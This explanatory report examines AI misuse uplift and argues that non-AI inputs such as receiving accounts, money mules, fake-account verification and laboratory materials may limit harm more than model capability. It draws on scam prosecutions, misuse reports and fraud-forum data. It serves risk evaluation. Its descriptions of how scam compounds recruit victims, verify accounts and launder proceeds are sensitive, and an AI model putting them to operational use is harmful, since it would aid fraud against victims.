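# Non-AI inputs as the limit on AI misuse: stolen material, accounts, payments, laundering and laboratory access

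## What misuse uplift is and what else an offence needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by defrauding people, spreading propaganda or planning an attack. Researchers, AI companies and governments try to estimate "uplift", the amount a given model adds to such harm. Most of their work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write text and computer code and advise a user on a plan. But an offence usually takes more than text and advice. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) called the other things an offender needs "AI-complementing capabilities". They pointed out that a design for a new toxin is only a problem if someone can produce and distribute the toxin, and that an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that appear authentic. It is an open question whether such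 inputs limit AI misuse more than the models' abilities do, and the answer matters for how to test models and where to put preventive effort.

### One investment scam from start to finish

In January 2026 a federal court in California sentenced Jingliang Su, a Chinese national, to 46 months in prison for his part in laundering the proceeds of an investment scam. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Role in Crypto Scam Targeting Americans*, Su's associates overseas approached Americans through social media, telephone calls, text messages and dating services, and won their trust. They then recommended investments in digital assets and steered victims to websites that imitated real trading platforms. Victims who paid in were told that their investments were growing.

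In fact the scammers had already taken the money. It passed through US shell companies (companies with no real business) and US bank accounts that the conspirators controlled, and more than $36.9 million then went to a single account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. On instructions from Su and others, the bank converted the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the US dollar, and sent it to a digital wallet in Cambodia. Associates there passed it on to the heads of scam centres. The government identified 174 American victims, who lost an average of about $212,000 each if they account for the whole sum.

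Prosecutors did not mention AI when they described the case, but other evidence shows what a language model can contribute to this type of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that the company had banned. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages to targets, produce images of forged passports and legal notices, and mock up a cryptocurrency trading screen. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 they also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. For a scheme like Su's, this evidence suggests roughly the following division of work.

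| Step | What a language model can do | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Write opening messages, research profiles | Telephone numbers, accounts or advertising to carry the messages |
| Holding conversations | Draft replies, translate, keep a persona consistent | A channel that stays open for weeks |
| Creating a fake identity | Invent a life story, help produce images of documents | Identity details that pass a platform's checks |
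| Opening contact accounts | Write the profile text | A working telephone number for each registration |
| Receiving the money | Write the payment instructions | A bank account or wallet, often in another person's or a company's name |
| Cash-out (turning proceeds into money the offender can keep and spend) | Translate messages, keep records | Launderers, and a bank or exchange that will convert the funds |

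The tasks in the model's column account for most of the hours worked in the scam. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust, which is repetitive, text-based work that follows a script. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technical systems and managed everyone else. But whether anybody gets paid depends on the last two rows, because even a scam that wins its targets' trust earns nothing if it has nowhere to receive money.

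### What uplift measures

Uplift is the increase in an offender's success, speed or scale that comes from having an AI model, compared with the best tools available without it. In terms of harm it is a subtraction:

uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm without the model

Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate it from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, ten fraudsters each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Expected harm is then 10 × 20 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $100,000 a year. If a model lets each fraudster make 30 attempts and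 nothing else changes, expected harm rises to $150,000 and the uplift is $50,000. This result depends heavily on nothing else changing, because the fraudsters also need somewhere to send the extra victims' money.

The comparison is with existing tools, and those are often good. An offender without the model still has search engines, textbooks, message templates, translation software and hired or coerced staff. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model, so for a scam compound the alternative to a chatbot was a captive worker with a script. (Those interviews ended in 2025, and falling model prices could reverse the comparison.)

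Researchers use different baselines to measure uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compare a model with public tools such as internet search, open literature and community forums. Murray and colleagues start from a world in which attackers get negligible benefit from AI, then assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes the risk that remains after the developer's safeguards and subtracts the risk that existed before the model came out. The same model can therefore correctly be given three different uplift figures. An evaluator who counted older, freely downloadable models among the existing tools would probably get a smaller figure still. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy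 for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a difference between versions of a model.

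Step uplift is uplift on one task within an operation, such as writing messages. End-to-end uplift is uplift in completed harm, after every step. Pass-through is the share of step uplift that appears in end-to-end uplift, and it can range from none to all.

An experiment by Gressel and colleagues gives a good measurement of step uplift. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed to be human, a person with six hours' training in scam tactics and a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the person's. The sample is small, the two partners recommended different apps, and real scammers have months of practice that the trained humans lacked. Still, the gap is large, and it concerns the task that takes up most of a scam compound's labour.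 No volunteer sent money, so the experiment could not measure the end-to-end effect, which is whether a compound with a more persuasive chat partner would collect more money.

Capability, meaning what a model can do, is distinct from uplift. In a controlled study, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people with little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a model and others had only the internet. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They judged the model's instruction to be of expert level in 19% of cases in biology and up to 69% in chemistry, well above the study's 10% threshold in all four fields. Material uplift was much rarer. The researchers required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch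 and for revisions of existing plans, and only the radiological plans met that test. In the other fields, expert-level advice did not improve the plans by that margin over what people achieved with the internet alone. Even the radiological result may show only step uplift, because a gain at a single stage of a plan was enough to count, and it applies only to written plans, since nobody carried one out.

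### Five kinds of non-AI input

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that offenders typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. These non-AI inputs fall into five kinds.

Source material is whatever the offence exploits or passes off as genuine, such as stolen data, photographs or voice recordings. Workers in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied registered their profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. How much a model can help depends on the deception. It can invent a suitor without any source material, but an impostor needs a recording of a particular woman's son to imitate his voice.

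Reach means the accounts, advertising and telephone numbers that put a message in front of someone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that found American men in medical jobs by replying to their social media posts about golf. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average cost of getting a fake account past a platform's text-message check at $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. In *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, ran scam compounds with "phone farms" of thousands of telephones. The news site VietNamNet, reporting on the same indictment, put two of these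 facilities at 1,250 telephones each, controlling 76,000 accounts on one platform. Verifying that many accounts would cost about $20,000 at the average American price and about $375,000 at the Japanese price.

Offenders also need ways to move money, including payment services, laundering and money mules (people whose accounts receive stolen funds and pass them on). Daren Li, whom the same California court sentenced in his absence in February 2026, directed others to open US bank accounts for shell companies. He admitted that he and his associates had received at least $73.6 million from victims, and about four-fifths of it came through such companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

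Physical inputs include materials, equipment and premises. The ingredients of a toxin are the standard example. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to chemicals and their precursors, and leaves information about them largely unrestricted.

People bring skill, trust and a willingness to take part. In the scam compounds, junior workers had to pass each victim to a senior specialist before any large sum changed hands, and insiders thought that stage too critical to automate. Accomplices also do things that no message can, such as putting their names on bank accounts. The Prince Group indictment describes both a Brooklyn network that moved money from more than 250 victims and bribes to officials abroad.

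### The argument in four premises

From these materials one can build a general argument that the danger of better models is smaller than their abilities suggest. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued along these lines about disinformation, where they take distribution to be the hard part. Stated generally, it runs:

1. The harm needs several inputs together, so that more of one is of little use without the others.
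2. AI increases only some of those inputs.
3. At least one of the others is scarce.
4. AI cannot supply the scarce input, and the offender does not already have it.

Therefore better models add little harm, evaluations of the model alone overstate the danger, and action belongs at the scarce input.

The recommendation about where to act is the weakest part of the conclusion, because an input can be scarce and still be hard for any government or company to control. Anderljung and Hazell accept that many misuses need inputs besides AI, but they still favour restricting some AI capabilities when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is possible.

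The premises are factual claims about a particular offence, so they can hold for some offences and not others. Making a toxin takes ingredients and laboratory work, so the argument seems to suit biology. Making a fake sexual image of an acquaintance takes little besides the software, a photograph that is probably already online, and a way to send the result, so it is hard to identify a scarce input. Scarcity also varies by place, as the prices of fake accounts show.

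How much a model helps depends on the offender as well as the offence. Zhang proposes describing a potential attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Somebody new to investment fraud may have none of the shell companies and launderers that Su's network relied on, and a chatbot will not provide them, whereas an established syndicate already has them. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the offenders it had banned by late 2025 were mostly adding AI to existing ways of working. That supports the first premise, since the model was one tool among several. It also counts against the fourth, because people with a working operation presumably had accounts, staff and a way to move money before they used a chatbot. For such a syndicate, the scarce input may well be the labour that a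 model replaces. OpenAI can only describe the offenders it catches, however, so the pattern may not extend to everyone.

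## How the scarcest input limits an operation, and how to find it

Suppose an AI model makes a scam gang three times better at writing to victims. The gang may then steal three times as much as before, slightly more, or the same amount, depending on how writing combines with the other inputs it needs. Inputs are complementary when they are worth more together than apart, as a persuasive message and a bank account are to a fraudster. Economists have several ways to represent how inputs combine, and the choice largely determines how much harm a better AI model appears to add.

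### Fixed proportions

Take an invented gang. Each month it has enough staff to converse with 400 victims, enough contact accounts to stay in touch with 300, and enough receiving accounts to take money from 60. Every completed fraud uses one unit of each, so output equals the smallest of the three numbers:

completed frauds = min(400, 300, 60) = 60

Receiving accounts are the binding input, or bottleneck, because their supply currently limits output. The other two inputs are slack, meaning the gang has more of them than it can use. If a chatbot tripled the gang's conversations, the gang would still commit 60 frauds, so the step uplift would be large but the pass-through would be zero. Doubling the receiving accounts would raise the total to 120 frauds.

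The binding input changes once the gang gets enough of it. The table follows the same invented gang as it expands.

| Change (the last three rows each build on the row before) | Conversation | Contact accounts | Receiving accounts | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Conversation tripled, nothing else | 1,200 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Back to the start, receiving accounts doubled | 400 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
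| Receiving accounts raised to 600 | 400 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Contact accounts doubled | 400 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Conversation tripled | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The same chatbot lets the large gang commit 200 more frauds a month but adds none for the small gang. A finding that AI adds little to fraud therefore applies only to the gangs studied, at the time they were studied, and can stop being true even if the model doesn't change.

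### Chains of probabilities

Fixed proportions suit inputs that an offender can count, such as accounts. Other parts of an offence are steps that each attempt either passes or fails. Say that half the people a gang contacts reply, a fifth of those who reply come to trust it, and a tenth of those who trust it pay. (These numbers are also invented.) The chance that any one contact ends in a payment is

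0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one in a hundred. If the gang doubles any of the three rates, it doubles the result to 0.02. Nothing is slack here, and the stages differ only in how much room they have to improve. The reply rate can at most double, since it cannot exceed 1, while the payment rate could in principle rise tenfold.

This makes the bottleneck claim much weaker. A model that only improves the reply rate can at most double the gang's income, however good it gets. But doubling would still be a large increase in fraud, and it would come from improving the stage that was already working best.

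In the app experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers complied with the model's request about 2.6 times as often as with the person's. If a real scam contained a step like that and all the other rates stayed the same, using the model would increase completed frauds by the same factor. But if the supply of receiving accounts were the limit, completed frauds would not increase at all.

The other rates may change, though. A more persuasive opening message also draws in people who are more doubtful than the usual respondents, and these people are more likely to drop out before they pay. Part of the gain at the first stage is then lost at the third.

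Most operations probably combine both forms. At the rates above, a gang that contacts 5,000 people a month finds 50 who are ready to pay. If it has 60 receiving accounts, it can handle ten more victims. A model that doubles the trust rate produces 100 willing victims, but the gang has enough accounts to complete only 60 frauds, so a step uplift of 100% becomes an end-to-end uplift of 20%.

### Partial substitution

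Offenders can also make trade-offs that neither of these models allows for. A gang short of receiving accounts might use its spare conversation to find richer victims, so that each account takes in more money. Economists measure how easily one input can do the work of another by the elasticity of substitution. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the standard formula for combining technology with human labour. If A is whatever a model supplies, H is everything else and the two have equal weights, it becomes

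output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls towards zero and the formula turns into fixed proportions. (At ρ = 0 it has to be replaced by its limit, the square root of A × H.)

When A and H are both 1, output is also 1. If A rises to 10 while H stays at 1, and the elasticity is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives output as a multiple of its original level for this and other cases.

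| Elasticity of substitution | AI input doubled | AI input up tenfold | AI input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | No ceiling |

Output always has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1, so the general argument that better models add little harm needs a low elasticity. The effect of a small improvement gives almost no clue to an operation's elasticity. In the worked case in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, both inputs start at 10 and the technology doubles. With an elasticity of 5, output rises from 10 to about 14.8. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives 13.3. An evaluator who measured the effect of a modest upgrade would have trouble telling these two cases apart, even though their outputs would differ greatly if models kept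 improving.

Increasing the AI input can have a large effect even when the elasticity is low. If the AI input starts at a tenth of the other input, it is the scarce one, and a tenfold increase in it multiplies output by 5.5 at an elasticity of 0.5. The effect also depends on the weights. At the same elasticity, a weight of 80% on the tasks that a model can do raises the ceiling from twice the original output to five times.

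Economics also gives a reason to expect partial substitution across a whole criminal population, even if no single gang can substitute one input for another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, many firms with fixed proportions add up to an economy with a constant elasticity of substitution below 1. In a simplified criminal example, ten gangs each complete 60 frauds a month, with six limited by receiving accounts and four by how many conversations they can hold. A model that doubles the number of conversations every gang can hold does nothing for the six, so someone who studied only one of them would report no uplift. But if the other four have enough accounts, their output doubles, and the total for all ten rises 40%, from 600 to 840.

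Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the lawful economy. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. They argue that slowly improving tasks are "weak links" that hold back growth even when other tasks improve very fast. Crime may work similarly, but a fraud needs perhaps six tasks while an economy needs an enormous range, so a gang may run out of weak links sooner.

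### When a model makes one input cheaper

A model can increase harm without improving any step if it does the same work for less money. Suppose it does for free the work that made up 40% of the cost of each attempt. Each attempt then costs 60% as much as before, so the same budget buys 1.67 times as many (1/0.6) and, if the success rate stays the same, produces 1.67 times as many victims. The saving can be much larger in a labour-intensive scam. In the Myanmar division where 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, replacing all of them with a free and equally good model would multiply attempts by 7.7, if staff were the only cost and every worker cost the same.

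The calculation assumes that the gang can buy more of everything else at the old price, which is doubtful when something else is scarce. Suppose, with invented figures, that each fraud brings in $1,000, that conversation costs $300 and contact accounts cost $100 per victim, and that gangs have far more willing victims than receiving accounts. Gangs will compete for receiving accounts until the price of using one approaches the remaining $600. If a model then makes conversation free, gangs can pay up to $900 for one. The number of frauds stays the same, at least at first, and the suppliers of receiving accounts collect the savings.

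A higher price may also bring in more suppliers. Students who would not lend their bank details for $600 might do so for $900, and a launderer who makes more per account can afford to recruit harder. In that case the model does increase fraud, though slowly and indirectly. The size of the increase depends on how readily new accounts appear when the price rises, which cannot be measured by testing the model.

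### Barriers to entry and bottlenecks to scale

So far the gang already exists. Some inputs matter because an offender cannot begin without them, and others because they limit how large an operation can grow. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship in which these are separate problems. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, summarise their account as a trajectory with six stages:

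1. Preconditions make the crime possible at all.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or access to a particular resource, keep most people out.
3. Those who get in look for pathways to scale and compete to exploit them.
4. Bottlenecks inhibit the growth of an operation that already works.
5. Growth continues if defenders are largely absent or ineffective.
6. Saturation, including competition over resources, sets a hard limit.

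An offender has to overcome a barrier to entry only once, but a bottleneck recurs with every additional victim. In the terms Murray and colleagues use to calculate expected harm, lowering a barrier increases the number of attackers, while easing a bottleneck lets each attacker do more.

Someone who cannot write fluent English will struggle to defraud American victims. A language model removes that barrier, but the newcomer still needs receiving accounts, which are in short supply. Suppose ten gangs complete 60 frauds each, using one receiving account per fraud, and a model allows five more gangs to start. If the new gangs can recruit their own account holders, the total rises from 600 frauds to 900. If all fifteen gangs share the existing 600 accounts, the total stays at 600 and each gang averages 40.

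*Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, notes that specialised suppliers lower the barriers to entry by letting aspiring criminals outsource parts of an offence. A beginner who can rent a laundering service no longer needs to know a launderer. But renting does not add laundering capacity, so laundering can remain a bottleneck even when it is no longer a barrier to beginners.

Hughes and colleagues write that, for many types of cybercrime, a key barrier to scale is automating the "boring" logistics of administration, cashing out and customer management. They judge that writing code, the skill most often discussed in connection with AI and hacking, did not limit scale or success in the first place.

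Lack of finance makes both obstacles harder to overcome. The *Silicon den* researchers explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new services out of its profits. A legal start-up short of payment capacity could borrow to buy more. The money a criminal gang saves on wages by using a model may be one of its few sources of investment, which is another way cheaper labour could eventually relieve a bottleneck elsewhere.

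Whether a barrier to entry or a limit on scale matters more depends on the harm. Fraud does most of its damage through volume, so limiting its scale is valuable even when entry is easy. Protection against an attack that needs to succeed only once comes almost entirely from the barrier to entry.

### Money mules and stolen passwords

Bank fraud in the 2000s is one example. Thieves stole large numbers of online banking passwords by phishing (luring people to fake websites) and with software that records keystrokes. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that the supply of money mules, not the supply of passwords, limited how much money the thieves made.

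Florêncio and Herley's argument begins with Regulation E, a US rule that limits a bank customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days. The limit applies even to careless customers. If a password were enough to send money away irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could move their own savings to a hidden second account, report a theft and claim a refund. Banks could not offer refunds on those terms for long, so Florêncio and Herley infer that such transfers must be hard to make with a password alone. The bank can take back money that a thief moves with a stolen password.

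A mule gets round this problem. The thief sends money from the victim's account to the mule, who believes the transfer is part of a job. The mule keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method, such as a wire transfer abroad. The gains and losses for a $100 transfer with a 10% commission are as follows.

| | Victim | Bank | Mule | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone discovers the fraud | −$100 | $0 | +$10 | +$90 |
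| After the bank refunds the victim and reverses the payment to the mule | $0 | $0 | −$90 | +$90 |

The thief ends up with the mule's money. If the mule cannot repay it, the bank is left with a bad debt, and Florêncio and Herley guess that banks recover about 30%. The victim's account mainly makes the mule's task look legitimate and puts funds in the mule's account for a few days.

Mules are hard to recruit and can be used only briefly. Sending too little through a mule wastes that time, but sending too much may alert the bank or tempt the mule to keep the money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, a later paper by Florêncio and Herley, cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules. He reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. At about one transfer per mule, using the roughly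 303,000 passwords that one network of infected computers was collecting each year would have required some 300,000 mules. Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen credentials might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to one.

If that is even roughly right, a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud. At 10,000 to one, thieves could lose 99% of their passwords and still have a hundred for every transfer a mule could make. Florêncio and Herley compare this to a "large lake" that drains through a "narrow pipe". They concluded that banks gained more from investing in detecting fraudulent transfers than in stronger logins, and that the effective remedy was to make mules harder to recruit.

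Gangs kept most transfers just under $10,000, the level above which banks had to file a report, so an account holding that much was as good as a richer one. Thieves with passwords to spare may use the richest accounts first, but if a small fall in theft meant they lost some of these, they could use others that held enough.

The later paper itself gives a stronger reason for doubt. It calls mule recruitment only a "good candidate" for the bottleneck and gives equal weight to the banks' fraud detection. It lists five thefts from small organisations that Krebs had documented, in which thieves took about $5 million and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. At that rate thieves keep about one dollar in five, and raising that to two in five would double their proceeds without any more mules. Recruitment limited how much money thieves could move, while detection lowered the chance that they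 kept it, and the evidence does not settle which mattered more.

### The low price of stolen passwords

Price was an important part of the case. Sellers on underground markets offered bank credentials for about 5% of face value or less, so a login for an account holding $2,000 might cost $100. Florêncio and Herley reasoned that a thief would be unlikely to give up 95% of the value if emptying the account were easy. These prices are what we would expect when inputs are needed in fixed proportions, because an input in surplus is worth little and most of the proceeds go to whoever supplies the scarce one.

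In an earlier paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), the same two researchers explained these prices without assuming a shortage of mules. They argued that the online chat channels where criminals traded were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. Buyers could not tell honest sellers from rippers, so they offered everyone a low price. In the paper's example, a stolen card number could support $350 of fraud on average, but if banks stop 90% of it, the number is worth $35. Suppose it sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money. A buyer who pays $350 for a hundred numbers needs $700 back, which takes only 20 good ones. The price therefore makes sense if 80% of the numbers on offer are worthless.

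In 2010, Florêncio and Herley answered their own earlier argument by noting that cheating lowers the price of a password but not the worth of one that works, whereas a shortage of mules lowers both. They are right, but the two effects can't be separated by looking at the price. A table in the 2009 paper, taken from the security company Symantec, provides a partial check. On the same kind of channel, people advertised cash-out services for 8% to 50% of the total value. A thief who found an honest and reliable cashier at the top rate would keep half the money, ten times what a buyer would pay for the password. So either such cashiers were very hard to find or most of their attempts failed. Either explanation supports the claim that emptying accounts was the difficult part, but not the narrower claim that a shortage of mules was the reason.

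All these figures are asking prices. Herley and Florêncio note that none of the market studies they reviewed had confirmed a sale. They also expected successful gangs to avoid the open channels and deal with partners they trusted, at prices researchers would not see. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, treats it as a paradox that cybercrime became a specialised industry despite intense distrust. If some offenders have found ways to trust each other, prices from open channels, where cheating is common, are a poor guide to what limits the larger operations.

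### Victims who send the money themselves

Florêncio and Herley confined their conclusions to the theft of bank passwords from US consumers. The first step of their argument fails for the investment scam whose proceeds Jingliang Su helped to launder, because the victims made the payments themselves. Regulation E protects against unauthorised transfers, so a victim deceived into sending money usually has no claim to the same refund. Without a refund or reversal, discovery doesn't change the outcome of the $100 transfer, and the victim is still down $100 while the mule keeps $10 and the thief keeps $90. The receiving account may also last longer and serve more victims, because someone who believes in an investment can take months to complain.

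Thieves originally used money mules to turn reversible transfers into irreversible ones. When a victim pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, the transfer is already irreversible, so the thief doesn't need a mule for that purpose.

That leaves the cash-out, where one account in the Bahamas received more than $36.9 million in Su's case. Moving the same sum through mules, with each making one transfer of just under $10,000, would have taken about 3,700 mules. This comparison somewhat understates the work in Su's scheme, because somebody had to open the shell-company accounts through which the money reached the Bahamas. Still, it suggests that a well-connected syndicate can avoid a shortage that would stop a small gang.

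Global Anti-Scam Org goes further in an analysis of scam compounds' finances, arguing that controls on transactions mostly affect intermediaries whom the compounds can replace, and leave the people who authorise and coordinate the payments largely untouched. If that is right, individual receiving accounts are necessary for the fraud but do not limit it, and the scarce input may be the relationships and organisation that keep producing new ones. The mule argument is still a good example of how to look for a bottleneck, but its conclusion is specific to one type of fraud under one refund rule.

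It also applies only to offenders who want money. Florêncio and Herley thought it good news that hackers had turned from sport to profit, because getting away with money is much harder than causing damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's economic benefits but may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great harm to everyone who depends on the chain. His examples are of a bad actor using a highly capable model to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker needs no mules, and may not need any of the other inputs that limit a fraudster.

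### Four tests for a binding input

An investigator rarely has figures like 400, 300 and 60 for a real gang, and has to infer from outside which input limits it. Prices, unused stocks, how output responds to a change in supply, and the offenders' own efforts all offer some evidence, but each can mislead.

Relative prices are often the easiest evidence to get. An input that limits the operation should take a large share of the proceeds, while a plentiful one should be cheap. Cheating distorts prices, as it did for stolen passwords, and so does danger. A cashier's fee partly pays for the risk of arrest, so it would be high even if cashiers were plentiful. Unit prices can also make an input look more abundant than it is. Verifying a fake American account costs an average of $0.26, a tiny fraction of the takings from one victim. But if the platform deletes most such accounts within days, a gang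 may use hundreds of them for each completed fraud, and the relevant figure is their total cost.

A large unused stock suggests that an input is slack. One study that Florêncio and Herley cite found 10,770 banking passwords where malware had left them for thieves to collect, and another source reported 300,000 from a single piece of malware. But a large stock can be mostly useless. On one chat channel, 22% of the card numbers that people posted failed a basic arithmetic check and were no better than random digits. Gangs may also keep spare accounts to replace any that are deleted, so an unused stock is not always a surplus. Other inputs can be slack without leaving a stock to count, such as the hours when a scam worker has nobody to write to.

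The most direct test is to see how the number of completed crimes changes when the supply of one input changes. It works best for small changes, and better for increases than for cuts. Suppose the police reduce the number of victims the invented gang can talk to from 400 a month to 40. Frauds fall from 60 to 40, so conversation looks like the bottleneck, even though the gang began with more than six times the conversation capacity it could use. A large cut shows only that an input is necessary. In a probability chain, the test cannot single out any stage, because output responds to all of them.

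An input can also seem vital a week after a raid and unimportant a year later, because offenders who lose a supplier look for another, a response known as displacement. Florêncio and Herley had no evidence of this kind for mules and inferred the bottleneck from the refund rule, the prices and the stocks.

Offenders' choice of targets can help show what limits them, if they work hardest where extra work earns the most. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, although it handled only $12 billion in transactions. The four largest US financial firms held more than $4 trillion and attracted less than 1% of attacks. Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves went where money was easy to get out. They point to Fidelity, one of the four, whose customers logged in with just a username and password, while PayPal offered a stronger login to those who wanted it. That is good evidence that getting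 money out mattered more than getting into accounts. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since an email sent to random people was probably more likely to reach a PayPal user than a Fidelity customer.

Effort is most misleading when an input takes a lot of labour but isn't scarce. *Crime is boring* describes a cybercrime industry that outsources tedious maintenance and infrastructure jobs to poorly paid contractors. Their hours measure the labour a model might save, but not what limits output. Online discussion is also a poor measure of effort, because hackers prize technical skill for cultural reasons, while Hughes and colleagues consider it only marginally important to success. Beginners also crowd into whatever is easiest to start. Almost anyone could try to steal passwords, and Florêncio and Herley describe how the average return falls as more thieves arrive and defenders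 respond. People can therefore put a lot of effort into an input because it is easy to take up, even when operations already have more of it than they can use.

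## Fraud and extortion: where AI helps and where cash-out still limits

If getting paid is the hard part of fraud, AI could transform the earlier work without much changing what criminals earn. Researchers can look for signs of this on online forums where fraudsters swap advice, by counting how often AI comes up and reading what people say they have gained from it. A few extortion attacks have also left detailed technical records. Loss figures measure harm more directly, but most come from victims' complaints or from companies that sell protection.

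### Where fraudsters talk about AI

Dread is a Reddit-like discussion forum reachable only through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities and locations. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its fraud communities, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from technical capability to laundering and cash-out, and searched the text for 32 AI-related terms, including ChatGPT, "deepfake" and the names of chatbots for criminals, such as WormGPT.

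In the table, an AI mention is a post or comment that contains at least one of the terms. The last column shows how many mentions each stage would have at the average rate of 0.30% for all nine communities.

| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share | Mentions at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (hacking tools, malware) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% | 196 |
| Acquisition (stolen cards and data) | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% | 306 |
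| Technique (fraud methods) | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% | 514 |
| Identity (forged documents) | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% | 50 |
| Execution (attacks on banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% | 19 |
| Extraction (laundering and cash-out) | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% | 34 |

The laundering community has only five mentions of AI, which is low even for its small size. At the average rate, it would have about 34. The hacking community raises that average because it accounts for 62% of all mentions. Without it, the rate falls to 0.14% and laundering would have about 15 mentions, so launderers still talk about AI only about a third as often as other fraudsters do.

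Sundriyal and colleagues' data support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that AI "saturates" the communities where people build up knowledge and leaves the operational stages largely untouched. People at only one of the six stages talk about AI fairly often, and even there 99% of posts and comments don't mention it. The other five stages are all below the average. Forgers mention AI slightly more often than people discussing fraud methods, and people who deal in stolen cards, one of the supposedly saturated groups, mention it only about twice as often as launderers.

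How often people discuss AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. A hacking forum attracts people who like software, and they would probably discuss ChatGPT whether or not it made them any money. A launderer who uses a chatbot to translate messages has little reason to announce it, and may do business only in private. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the low figures for the last stages reflect a real ceiling, a delay in adoption or the way operators talk in semi-public places. The data also start almost five years before ChatGPT came out, which lowers every percentage in the table. The first AI mention in the laundering community dates from February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

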